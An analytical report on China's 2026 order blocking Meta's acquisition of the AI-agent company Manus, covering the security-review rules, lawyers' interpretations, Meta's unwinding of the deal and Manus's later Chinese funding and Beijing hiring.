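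Quartz (2026), reporting on the order, noted that Meta had said in March that the deal was lawful. Reportedly, neither company had asked China for approval, so Meta's claim can be true under Chinese law only if the purchase did not need approval. That depends on what the security review covers.

### How the security review works

The rules are the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which the NDRC and MOFCOM jointly issued in December 2020. The foreign investor or the Chinese parties must file before the investment takes place. UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* has an English text of the measures.

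The parties must file any investment in military industries or near military sites, whatever the size of the stake. In a longer list of sectors, they must file only if the foreign investor gains actual control. That list includes farm products, energy, equipment manufacturing, infrastructure, transport, cultural products, finance, information technology and internet services, "key technologies", and other important areas related to national security. The Measures do not define "important" or "key" and, unlike the export catalogue, do not list technologies.

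A foreign investor has actual control if any one of the following is true:

- It holds more than half of the company's shares.
- It holds less than half, but its votes can significantly affect decisions by the board or the shareholders.
- It can significantly affect the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology in some other way.

The review has up to three stages:

| Stage | Time limit | Possible results |
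|---|---|---|
| Preliminary decision | 15 working days | No review necessary, or a general review |
| General review | 30 working days | Clearance, or a special review |
| Special review | 60 working days, which the office can extend | Clearance, clearance with conditions, or prohibition |

Time the parties spend supplying extra documents does not count toward the review period. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) puts the extension at up to 60 working days, though the Measures set no limit. The parties may not make the investment during the review. They can change their plan, which restarts the review period, or drop it, which ends the review.

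If the office prohibits an investment that has already been made, the investor must dispose of the shares or assets by a deadline and do whatever else is needed to restore the earlier position. Parties who never filed are first ordered to file, and they face forced disposal under that rule only if they refuse. The Measures contain no fines, but a violation goes on the offender's record in the national credit information system. Chambers points out that the Foreign Investment Law rules out any appeal to another authority or a court.

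### Applying the tests to Manus

Control is easy to establish because Meta bought every share. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Measures relating to security review of foreign investment in China* translates the threshold as 50 per cent or more, and UNCTAD translates it as more than 50 per cent, but Meta's purchase meets both.

The sector test is nearly as easy for the government to meet. An AI agent is an information technology product, and O'Melveny notes that in recent years people have accepted that these broad categories include AI. Meta could have argued that a product with almost no users in China was not "important" there, but the office decides what the word means, and nobody can challenge its decision in court. Morgan Lewis thinks this is one reason officials preferred the security review to the export controls, under which they would have had to match Manus's software to a catalogue entry.

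Nobody outside the government knows what harm to national security the office found. Zhou, the JunHe lawyer, suggests that officials saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese rules, and the sale as strengthening a rival country. Morgan Lewis adds that China has an interest in stopping companies from taking abroad what they gained from public research funding and university training. This explanation fits Manus poorly because its founders had turned down money from local governments, although Xiao Hong did study at a public university. Chambers raises the possibility that a large American company might buy a promising rival to remove a competitor. That also fits poorly, because Meta kept selling Manus and was building it into its own products.

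The most convincing explanation for the order, which analysts had already given in January, is that a successful sale would have shown other founders how to leave China.

The schedule is harder to reconstruct because the office has not published the date on which it started. The three stages can take up to 105 working days, or about five months, but only about 73 working days passed between MOFCOM's first statement on 8 January and the order. The first two stages would have used at most 45 of those days, which left about 28 for a special review.

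It is also unclear whether anyone filed. Under the Measures, a prohibition follows a review of an investment that the parties have reported. The office can demand a filing, so Meta or Manus may have made one under pressure in early 2026. Because the office can ask questions and accept conditions, Chambers infers that the prohibition probably followed failed negotiations. This is plausible, but the notice doesn't mention any. If officials objected to American ownership itself, few if any conditions acceptable to Meta would have satisfied them.

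### How rules on investment in China reached a Singapore company

The Measures apply to investment foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within China's territory. The three forms they list are starting a new project or company in China, acquiring the shares or assets of a domestic company, and investing in China by other means. Meta bought a Cayman parent whose main company was in Singapore. The word "indirectly" lets officials look past a holding company, but each listed form still involves a project, company or other investment in China.

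Zhou explains the order by saying that Chinese regulators generally look at the substance of a transaction rather than where the holding company is located. They may treat the sale of an offshore parent as foreign investment in a sensitive Chinese business if engineers developed the core technology in China, or if key people, data or research remain closely tied to the country. O'Melveny cites similar links in explaining the order and reads the word "project" as a sign that officials were looking beyond any particular legal entity.

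Chambers, whose author is a Chinese disputes lawyer, sets out the argument step by step:

1. Manus's research began in Beijing, which gives China a connection to the business through its own territory.
2. The product, the technology and the team stayed much the same while the legal owner changed. Officials could therefore treat the restructuring and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter.
3. The words "directly or indirectly" connect Meta's offshore purchase to that earlier activity in China.
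4. Meta gained control of the whole business, which brought the case within the review.

On this account, Meta's purchase only prompted the review, and the legal basis was what had happened in China before it.

The word "project" supports little of this, because the office may have meant only "this deal". O'Melveny and Chambers take the word to mean that Meta was buying "the Manus project". Xinhua's English version uses it for the acquisition, and the version from the state broadcaster, CGTN (2026), omits it. The Measures use "project" for a new investment.

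Officials could also reach the same result in a more ordinary way, without a theory about where the technology came from. Chambers starts from Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, where engineers built the early version of Manus, but it is not clear that Meta bought any part of that company. Beijing Red Butterfly is a better candidate, since it would normally have come with the Cayman parent. Buying a Chinese company through its foreign parent is a plain case of "indirectly" acquiring a domestic company's shares.

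That route explains why China could review the purchase, but not why it cancelled all of it. Beijing Red Butterfly probably had few staff left by December 2025, and Meta could have sold or closed that one company. To justify undoing the purchase of the Singapore business as well, the office needed the substance-over-form reading, under which the whole of Manus was a Chinese business.

Morgan Lewis writes that Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company before the sale. That would make the order even bolder, because China would have had little to rely on except the technology's origin. But The Wire China found Beijing Butterfly Effect still on the register in January 2026.

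### Objections to the broad reading

The main objection is that the text of the Measures covers investment within China, and a business does not remain within China just because its engineers once worked there. The Measures also contain no rule on how long a Chinese origin counts, or how much Chinese work makes a business Chinese. Chambers concedes that the boundary is blurred and that companies will struggle to know in advance how much connection to China is enough.

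Foreign precedents help China's position less than they seem to. Chambers cites the European Commission's 2001 decision to block a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell. The published thresholds in European law for such cases were combined worldwide sales of more than €5 billion and sales within the Community of more than €250 million for each company. Chambers also cites the American measures against TikTok, which had about 170 million American users. Both cases show that governments intervene in deals between foreign companies or force foreign companies to sell. But General Electric, Honeywell and TikTok were all doing a great deal of business in the intervening government's territory at the time, whereas Manus had left China.

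China had disregarded offshore parents before. Zhou mentions an example from before the current Measures, Coca-Cola's failed bid for the juice maker Huiyuan. Huiyuan had a Cayman parent too, but its factories and customers were in China.

Defenders of the order can reasonably reply that if a company could escape review by moving its staff abroad a few months before a sale, any company with good lawyers would do so. Morgan Lewis counts the credibility of the review regime among the interests the decision served. This argument supports having a rule about recent departures, but the Measures did not contain one.

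The order may also rest on the broader National Security Law, which, according to Chambers, provides for the review of key technologies and of network products and services as well as foreign investment. The office said only that it had acted in accordance with laws and regulations. No court can hear the case, so the legal basis will probably remain unclear unless the government publishes its reasoning.

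### What the notice contains and what lawyers have added

Commentators have so often supplied explanations missing from the notice that these are now repeated as official findings. The notice does not even name the buyer, but Yuyuan Tantian's *The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, restated the decision as a ban on "Meta's acquisition of Manus".

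| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The office prohibited a foreign purchase of Manus and told the parties to cancel it | The notice |
| The buyer was Meta | Not in the notice, but not in doubt. Yuyuan Tantian and the press supplied the name |
| The office used the Measures on foreign investment | An inference from which office issued the notice. It is almost certainly right |
| Officials considered where the engineers developed the technology and gained their expertise | An inference, which Morgan Lewis presents as the NDRC's own reasoning |
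| Officials saw the move to Singapore as evasion | Zhou's inference |
| Manus broke the rules on technology exports or data | No Chinese authority has announced such a finding |

The inference about the technology's origin matters most to other companies. It fits the breadth of the order and what officials had been investigating since January. But the Chinese government has never published a test based on where a technology originated, so lawyers who advise clients to check where a product's engineers worked are relying on this inference.

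### What became of the pledge

If the office did judge Manus by its origins, most of what Meta had promised made no difference in China.

Meta's promise to end Chinese ownership was irrelevant to the review, which examines whether a foreign investor gains control. Meta gained complete control by buying out Tencent, HSG, ZhenFund and the founders. Leaving the Chinese investors a minority stake would not have helped, since Meta would still have held more than half of the shares.

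The promise to end services in China was no more useful, because having no customers there does not change where a company developed its product. Morgan Lewis's lawyers have seen American investors ask for such steps in contracts, which may require key staff to leave China, or the company to block Chinese internet addresses and remove its Chinese-language pages. Pension funds and other institutions worry about their exposure to China and press fund managers, who then press the companies. These clauses protect the investor from the Treasury but can increase the risk in Beijing, where Morgan Lewis warns that officials may see the steps as evidence of a coordinated effort to extract technology.

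Ending the remaining operations might have mattered if the office had relied only on the indirect purchase of Beijing Red Butterfly. Manus could then have removed the problem by selling or dissolving that company before Meta bought the group. Meta promised to end operations in China, but it did not promise to do so before the purchase.

Fewer operations in China also gave officials less to seize or shut down. A Chinese order has no automatic force in Singapore or the United States. Morgan Lewis argues that China's ability to enforce one depends on what the parties still have in the country, listing the buyer's commercial interests, the founders' personal and family ties, and the acquired company's staff, data and customers. The pledge reduced only the company's staff, data and customers there. Meta still earned billions from Chinese advertisers, and Xiao and Ji Yichao were reportedly unable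 to leave China when the order came.

Morgan Lewis adds that the order could make Manus look more Chinese to American officials. If China can undo the sale of a company in Singapore, they may conclude that the company never really left China. That reaction is politically plausible, but it does not follow from the outbound investment rules, because being able to veto one sale does not obviously mean being able to direct a company's management.

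### American money in Chinese AI companies

On 24 April, before the order, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology companies to reject American capital in funding rounds unless they had explicit approval. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the restrictions stemmed from the Manus sale. The companies included the model developers StepFun and Moonshot AI, which was seeking up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion.

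Regulators also wanted ByteDance to get approval before letting existing shareholders sell to American investors. Reuters first reported that regulators had told ByteDance this, then corrected the story to say that they had "decided on" the restriction, so ByteDance may not have received an instruction by then.

On 22 May, the NDRC denied part of this, saying it had never told technology companies to refuse foreign investment, according to investingLive's *Beijing's state planner softens tone on foreign investment in Chinese technology sector* (2026). It said such investment was welcome if it complied with Chinese law and did not harm national security. The denial and Bloomberg's report can both be true, because Bloomberg had described a requirement to ask permission rather than an order to refuse investment. But an approval process without a timetable may work much like a ban for a start-up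 that needs money within weeks.

Regulators were also making the red-chip structure less attractive by restricting companies with offshore parents from listing in Hong Kong. StepFun, which was considering a $500 million listing there, had begun before the order to dismantle its offshore companies and bring its capital back to China, the opposite of Manus's move. Bloomberg's sources expected this to take months and perhaps lead to a large tax bill. Withers cited both the order and the listing restrictions in asking whether 2026 was a watershed for foreign investors in China.

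The Measures can also apply to investors who own far less than half of a company, because significant influence over its staff, finances or technology counts as control. On the wording alone, officials could have asked whether Benchmark's investment, which brought a board seat, needed a filing, though no report suggests that they did. Morgan Lewis notes that minority investors in such cases can lose their chance to sell but usually cannot direct the company's response.

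The lawyers mostly advise buyers to ask regulators first. Chambers recommends making approval a condition of closing, and O'Melveny suggests that some buyers approach the NDRC voluntarily. Morgan Lewis also proposes alternatives to a takeover, such as licensing the technology or lending money that converts into shares only after regulators agree. These alternatives would have suited Meta poorly because it wanted the team before the new year. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, a commentary for AI practitioners, called the order a blow to investment and technical exchange between the two countries.

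James Zimmerman, who chairs the American Chamber of Commerce in China, was calmer, saying it was too early to speak of a major change in how companies deal with their Chinese partners. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) summarised his remarks in July.

### Singapore-washing after the order

Many commentators concluded that moving to Singapore no longer works. Zhou writes that the strategy will fail if the business remains, in substance, a Chinese strategic asset. The Next Web's *China formalises tougher outbound-investment rules after the Meta-Manus blockade* says an offshore structure no longer reliably protects a Chinese-founded start-up that accepts a foreign takeover offer.

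The order is strong evidence for this, because Manus had moved far more than its legal registration. A company that registers in Singapore but keeps its laboratory in Shanghai has a weaker case than Manus did. Chinese officials can review it as an ordinary domestic company, and US officials may still consider it Chinese.

However, the office stopped the sale and did not forbid Manus's move to Singapore. The Measures call for restoring the situation that existed before the investment, when Manus was already an independent company run from Singapore. The notice did not require Manus to bring its engineers or code back to Beijing. The full title of Yuyuan Tantian's piece similarly says that the order does not prohibit AI companies from going abroad.

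A Chinese-founded company can still have good reasons to move to Singapore, such as finding foreign customers or using American models, but it can no longer count on selling itself to a large American company afterwards. That matters most to venture investors, who usually make their money when a company is sold or listed. Because listing from offshore is also harder, they may pay less for the shares.

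### New rules and official assurances

The Chinese government continued to court foreign investors in general. Reed Smith's *China's 2026 action plan* describes wider access to service industries and tax breaks for investors who reinvest their profits in China. Yicai's *商务部：将加快修订出台关于外国投资者并购境内企业的规定* (2026) reported that a MOFCOM official promised in July to speed up new rules on foreign takeovers of Chinese companies. Those rules could clarify when buying an offshore parent counts as taking over a domestic company. The ministry is not known to have issued them by early December.

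Meanwhile the government gave itself a clearer way to stop a deal like Meta's. The State Council's outbound investment regulations, in force since 1 July, apply to companies, organisations and resident individuals in China. Article 15, translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, lets officials review outbound investments that may affect national security, and the transfer or disposal of the assets and rights involved. Haynes Boone's *China's first overarching outbound investment regulation* explains that this review power covers later sales of foreign assets that a Chinese company bought before the regulations existed.

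If the regulations had been in force in December 2025, officials could have reviewed Tencent's sale of its Manus shares without showing that Meta was investing in China. The founders' sales would have been harder to review, because the founders had moved to Singapore and might not have counted as residents of China. A promise to remove every Chinese owner would now probably be enough to prompt a review, because each owner in China would have to sell.

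The regulations' stated scope is investors in China, and their limits on sending technology abroad depend on existing export restrictions. The Next Web instead reads them as adopting a test based on where a technology originated. The fines are modest, at most 1 per cent of the investment for someone who makes a banned investment and refuses to stop. (The English translation gives 10 per cent, but the Chinese text has parts per thousand.) The power to order a sale of the shares is the more serious threat. The Financial Express' *China expands curbs on foreign deals, tech transfer after Meta-Manus block* reports that the regulations also let China punish foreign companies whose home countries restrict Chinese investment.

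The NDRC then revised its own, more detailed rules. Allen & Gledhill's *China's NDRC seeks public comments on revised Measures* (2026) describes the 21 August draft as extending supervision over the whole life of an investment. The final version, published on 22 October, replaced the 2017 rules on 1 December. It covers individuals as well as companies and adds annual reports, according to 魏 and 何's *《对外投资管理办法》发布 自12月1日起施行* (2026). Investors must also tell the authorities if a foreign country demands technology or data from them or makes them give up shares, which would include a US order forcing a Chinese shareholder out of a company like Manus.

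The US Treasury also proposed a new version of its outbound investment rules in October. On 24 October a MOFCOM spokesperson called the proposal a discriminatory expansion of the limits on investment in China and reserved the right to respond, according to *商务部回应美发布新版对外投资限制拟议规则* (谢, 2026). The spokesperson added that investing in China meant investing in the future.

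## May to December 2026: the separation and the new Chinese investment

China had ordered the parties to cancel a purchase that was already complete. Meta owned the shares, the sellers had their money, and Manus's staff were working in Meta's Singapore offices. Meta first cut the links between the two companies' systems and then, in August, sold Manus to a group led by its former Chinese investors. By October, Manus had raised more Chinese investment and was hiring in Beijing again.

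### Cutting the links

From the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) cites a memo seen by Bloomberg in which Meta told employees it was "sunsetting" Manus. Employees were to move existing Manus projects onto Meta's own systems and start nothing new on the platform.

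This came about five weeks after the order. It stopped the two workforces from sharing information but left customers' connections to Instagram and Ads Manager working. Those connections probably work like the ones Meta offers other software firms, where customers give the software access to their own accounts. If so, they were compatible with a full separation.

### The buyback

Strictly reversing the purchase would have required every former shareholder to return the money and take back the same shares. Meta could not force them to do that, and some did not want to.

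The three founders wanted to buy Manus at the $2 billion valuation that Meta had reportedly paid. They first explored raising about $1 billion from outside investors and might have added their own money to cover a gap, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is unwinding its $2 billion AI acquisition*. The remaining $1 billion would presumably have come from the founders and earlier investors reinvesting their proceeds.

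On 18 June The Information reported that HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent would take part in a $2 billion buyback of Manus, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Citing the same report, the journalist Deborah Sophia wrote that Benchmark would not take part. In July the Financial Times reported that Tencent was negotiating to become the largest shareholder, with less than half of the company. Dina's *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (2026) adds that some other former backers were also expected to stay out and that new investors could still join. Caixin later reported that the sale had gone through in August, with Tencent as the largest shareholder.

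Benchmark, reportedly the largest shareholder before Meta arrived, did not rejoin the owners in the buyback and had presumably kept its profit. If it had owned between 10.4 and 12 per cent, as Interconnected's guess implies, its share of a $2 billion price would have been roughly $210 million to $240 million, on an investment of about $60 million. US or Chinese limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies could explain why it stayed out, or it may have preferred the cash.

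Tencent very likely had to add new money. By the earlier estimate, it and HSG together had owned about 8.5 per cent, worth $170 million at this price. Reinvesting that sum would only have bought back their old stakes.

The buyers got a good price. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars, cites a June report by The Information that Manus's annualised revenue had reached about $500 million, up from $100 million when Meta acquired it. On those figures, Meta sold Manus for about four times its annual revenue, after buying it for at least 16 times. Meta had to sell, and by selling at the original price it gave up the gains from Manus's growth since the purchase. That price makes sense if the aim is to cancel the purchase, since each side gets back what it gave.

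### What Meta's accounts show

Meta's accounts help date its original payment for Manus. At the end of March, Meta still owed $2,169 million for acquisitions, so it could have paid Manus's shareholders either in late December or in April. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) recorded only $101 million of spending on acquisitions, which at first seems to rule out April.

However, American accounting rules generally count a payment for an acquisition as investment only if the buyer makes it around the time of the purchase. They count a much later payment as repaying a debt to the seller, which is financing. Meta's "other financing activities" came to an outflow of $2,347 million in the second quarter, after an inflow of $59 million in the first. The outflow was only slightly more than the debt at the end of March, and news reports said the Chinese investors had been paid by 28 April.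 This suggests that Meta paid in April, though that is an inference because Meta does not break the line down. If so, Meta paid most of the price about three months into the Chinese officials' investigation.

Meta's goodwill also fell by $1,128 million in the first half of 2026, from $24,534 million to $23,406 million. A write-down is an unlikely cause. It would have reduced profit without using any cash, so Meta would have had to add it back in its cash-flow statement, where the miscellaneous adjustments for the half-year come to minus $73 million. Two explanations remain plausible:

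- Meta was preparing to sell Manus and moved its share of the goodwill into a separate category for assets held for sale.
- Meta revised its first estimate of how much of the price was goodwill and how much was for identifiable assets such as software.

The first fits the timing well, but Meta mentions Manus nowhere in the results.

Evidence that Meta got its money back is weaker. Caixin puts the price of the August sale at $2 billion. DoNews' October analysis, *大厂夹缝中的Manus* (2026), also treats a buyback at the original price as completed but gives no source. Neither Meta nor the buyers have announced the terms, so the public does not know whether the buyers paid the full price at once.

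The money would belong in Meta's third-quarter accounts. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) lists only one special charge, $9.89 billion for a settlement over teenagers' mental health, and a loss on Manus could easily have gone unnoticed beside it. If Meta paid shareholders $2.5 billion and received $2 billion, it lost $500 million, or about 4 per cent of the quarter's operating income of $12.99 billion. Meta had also promised up to $500 million to retain employees, but how much of that it had paid by August is not public.

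### Why Manus deleted data and let users restore it

On 11 August Manus told its users that it would soon be independent and that some of them would have to act to keep their data. Manus' *A Note to Our Users* (2026) describes the procedure, in Singapore time:

1. Affected users could back up their data until 7:59 a.m. on 23 August. Anyone who created new work after making a backup had to make another.
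2. On 23 and 24 August Manus locked these users out and deleted what they had generated since 29 December 2025.
3. From 25 August they could restore their backups. Manus later said that there was no deadline for doing so.

Other users did not have to do anything. Manus said that the deletion was part of its separation from Meta, that regulations in certain jurisdictions required it, and that there had been no security breach. Manus named neither the jurisdictions nor the regulations, as *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) also observed.

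The data was probably deleted because of who would otherwise have handed it over. Manus had collected it while Meta owned the company, so selling Manus with the data would arguably have transferred it from an American group to largely Chinese owners. When users download their own files and upload them again, they make the transfer themselves. The purpose cannot have been to keep the data from the newly independent company, since Manus let users put it back two days later.

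One possible explanation is a US Justice Department rule that has, since April 2025, restricted transfers of large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data to companies at least half Chinese-owned. Manus gave the backup deadlines in American and European time as well as Singapore time, which suggests that some affected users were in those places. But this evidence is circumstantial, and a European privacy rule could also have played a part.

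A Chinese demand explains the deletion less well, because China's concern was that data might have reached Meta, and deleting files from Manus accounts would not remove any copies Meta had already made. Manus did not say whether Meta kept any. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), an account in Chinese state media, repeats Manus's explanation and does not connect the deletion to China's order.

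In the same notice, Manus said that Meta had acquired it on 29 December 2025, which agrees with the evidence in Meta's accounts.

On 1 September Manus announced that it had formally resumed independent operations under its founders. The NDRC has not published any statement that the separation satisfied its order.

### The October funding round

On 8 October Butterfly Effect announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, two Chinese investment firms, led the round, and Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund invested again. According to TechNode's *Manus parent Butterfly Effect completes more than $500 million funding round* (2026), the company disclosed neither its valuation nor its plans for the money.

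DoNews puts the valuation at about $4 billion and calls the round the largest yet for a Chinese start-up that specialises in agents. If the $4 billion includes the new money, the investors bought about 12.5 per cent of the company and valued the existing business at $3.5 billion, 75 per cent more than the August buyers had paid. If the $4 billion excludes the new money, they bought 11 per cent and valued the existing business at twice what the August buyers had paid about two months earlier.

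No public document gives the resulting stakes, but the founders and all known investors are now Chinese. Before Meta's purchase, it was uncertain whether Chinese persons held half of Manus. Now that Benchmark is no longer an investor, they very likely do, although some of the venture funds also manage foreign investors' money. Chinese ownership of Manus is probably higher than it was in 2025, although the sale to Meta was meant to end it.

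That could cause trouble with suppliers as well as investors. If Anthropic applies its ban on majority Chinese-owned customers, Manus will have to replace Claude in its service outside China too.

Tencent's position is also awkward because it sells a competing product, WorkBuddy, an AI agent for office work. DoNews reports that WorkBuddy receives more than 20 million visits a month on personal computers in China. As a minority shareholder, Tencent cannot run Manus alone, but it may learn a good deal about Manus's plans, depending on the terms of its investment.

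### Which Butterfly Effect is the parent

The October announcements name the parent only as "Butterfly Effect", a name that the Cayman, Singapore and Beijing companies share. Chinese reports have added to the confusion. *Manus母公司官宣完成超5亿美元融资，江西籍创始人重启国内布局* (凤凰网, 2026) says that the company opened a Wuhan branch in 2022, which must mean Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology because the Singapore company did not exist until 2023. The article also says that Meta bought "Butterfly Effect", but Meta bought the offshore group.

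The Cayman company is most likely still the parent. Meta owned it and could sell it without moving any business between countries, and no report describes a transfer of the Singapore company to a Beijing company. Manus also told users in August it would keep storing their data in the United States and Singapore.

This may change. The Information reported in June that Manus was considering becoming a China-incorporated joint venture to prepare for a listing in Hong Kong. The two plans are linked because China restricts Hong Kong listings by companies with an offshore parent. Incorporation in China would also make Manus a Chinese company under the American rules, whoever held the shares. There is no sign that the founders have carried out the plan, and AsiaOne cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that Manus would not begin the listing process before 2027.

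It is also unclear which company employs the new staff in Beijing. Beijing Red Butterfly, the old research subsidiary, would be a natural choice if Manus has kept it. Beijing Butterfly Effect is another possibility, but Xiao personally owned part of it according to the last known record.

### Hiring in Beijing and a product for China

On the day it announced the funding, Manus advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing. They ranged from engineers for the software that controls the agent to business analysts. Xiao received more than a thousand applications within a day, according to DoNews.

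Some of the new staff will work on a product for the Chinese market. 智东西's *Manus 2.0突然发布！挑战Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Manus first mentioned this on 28 September, when it released version 2.0 of its agent for users abroad and said it was forming a team to develop something for China. 凤凰网 adds that Manus is working with Chinese model developers. It would need their models in China anyway, since Claude is not available there.

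The 17 vacancies are too few to rebuild the China team, which Xiao had cut sharply a year earlier. The Wuhan branch alone had once employed more than 50 people. But the jobs cover product development and operations as well as engineering, so Manus seems to want a working business in Beijing, not only cheaper programmers for its foreign service.

Nobody has shown that the Chinese government required this. The April notice did not order Manus to return, and the company had ordinary reasons to do so. Its investors are Chinese, its founders know the labour market, and a Chinese business would help with a Hong Kong listing. But Xiao had been unable to leave the country for months while officials reviewed his company, and he would have understood what they wanted without an order.

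No Manus product for China had appeared by early December, as far as public reports show. 凤凰网 warned that large technology groups and other start-ups had filled the market while Manus was away, and that the new team was still a long way from a finished product.

The table sets the pledge beside the position in early December 2026.

| Commitment of December 2025 | Position in early December 2026 | What remains uncertain |
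|---|---|---|
| No continuing Chinese ownership interests | Reversed. Tencent is the largest shareholder according to Caixin. HSG and ZhenFund are back, and Boyu and IDG have joined them | The size of each stake, including the founders' |
| An end to services in China | Manus is preparing to reverse it. It has formed or is forming a team for a Chinese product | The launch date, and whether Monica.cn ever closed |
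| An end to operations in China | Reversed. Manus is recruiting for 17 jobs in Beijing | How many people already work there, and for which company |

Meta did not make these changes, because it no longer owned Manus.

### What Meta could not give back

Meta could return shares, shut off accounts and delete files, but its employees would still know what they had learned from Manus in the five months before the June separation. During that time they used the agent for their own work, shared offices with the people who built it and planned to connect it to Meta's advertising business. As the owner, Meta was also entitled to read all of Manus's code. No report describes an inspection of what Meta kept.

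In the June memo, Meta told employees to move their Manus projects onto its own systems, which is the most concrete evidence that Meta kept something after the separation. These projects were probably work employees had done with Manus, such as research or small applications, and not Manus's own code. But engineers can learn a lot about how a system works by rebuilding a project from it on another system.

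Meta then launched Muse, a rival to Manus, and Muse Wonder. In Meta's third-quarter results, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder the company's first frontier model (Meta, 2026). Muse had more than five million downloads in under a month, according to DoNews, and 智东西 presented Manus 2.0 as a challenge to it.

Meta may have built Muse with what it had learned from Manus, but nobody has published evidence that Muse contains Manus's code or that Manus's engineers worked on it. Meta owned Manus for about eight months and launched Muse in the quarter in which it sold the company. It had planned from the beginning to put Manus's agents into its own products, so studying them was the purpose of the deal. But Meta also had a large AI laboratory of its own, and Ji Yichao had described several of Manus's main techniques in public in 2025, so similarities between the two products would be weak evidence that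 Meta had used what it learned from owning Manus.

Training a model on an agent's task records would be harder to undo than copying them. These records detail each step of a task, including the ones that failed, which makes them useful for teaching a model to do similar work. If Meta trained Muse on them, deleting the originals in August would not have removed what the model had learned. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but it has not publicly ruled it out.

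The code that Meta saw is already going out of date, though Meta may have seen its replacement too. Manus 2.0 runs on a new framework called Cascade, which in one test configuration used 23.2 per cent fewer tokens than the previous system, finished tasks 28.2 per cent faster and cost 32 per cent less to run. Manus released it only four weeks after becoming independent, so its engineers must have done much of the work while Meta still owned the company. The sale agreement presumably settled who owns Cascade, since Manus is openly selling it.

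Manus's staff also gained knowledge of Meta. Until June, they had some access to its internal data systems, and they had helped plan how agents would work with its advertising tools. They now work for a company whose largest shareholder is Tencent. Meta presumably has confidentiality agreements with them, which normally forbid former employees to pass on documents or trade secrets. Such agreements do not stop engineers from using their general skill and experience, and Meta would find it hard to tell from outside whether they were using that or confidential information.
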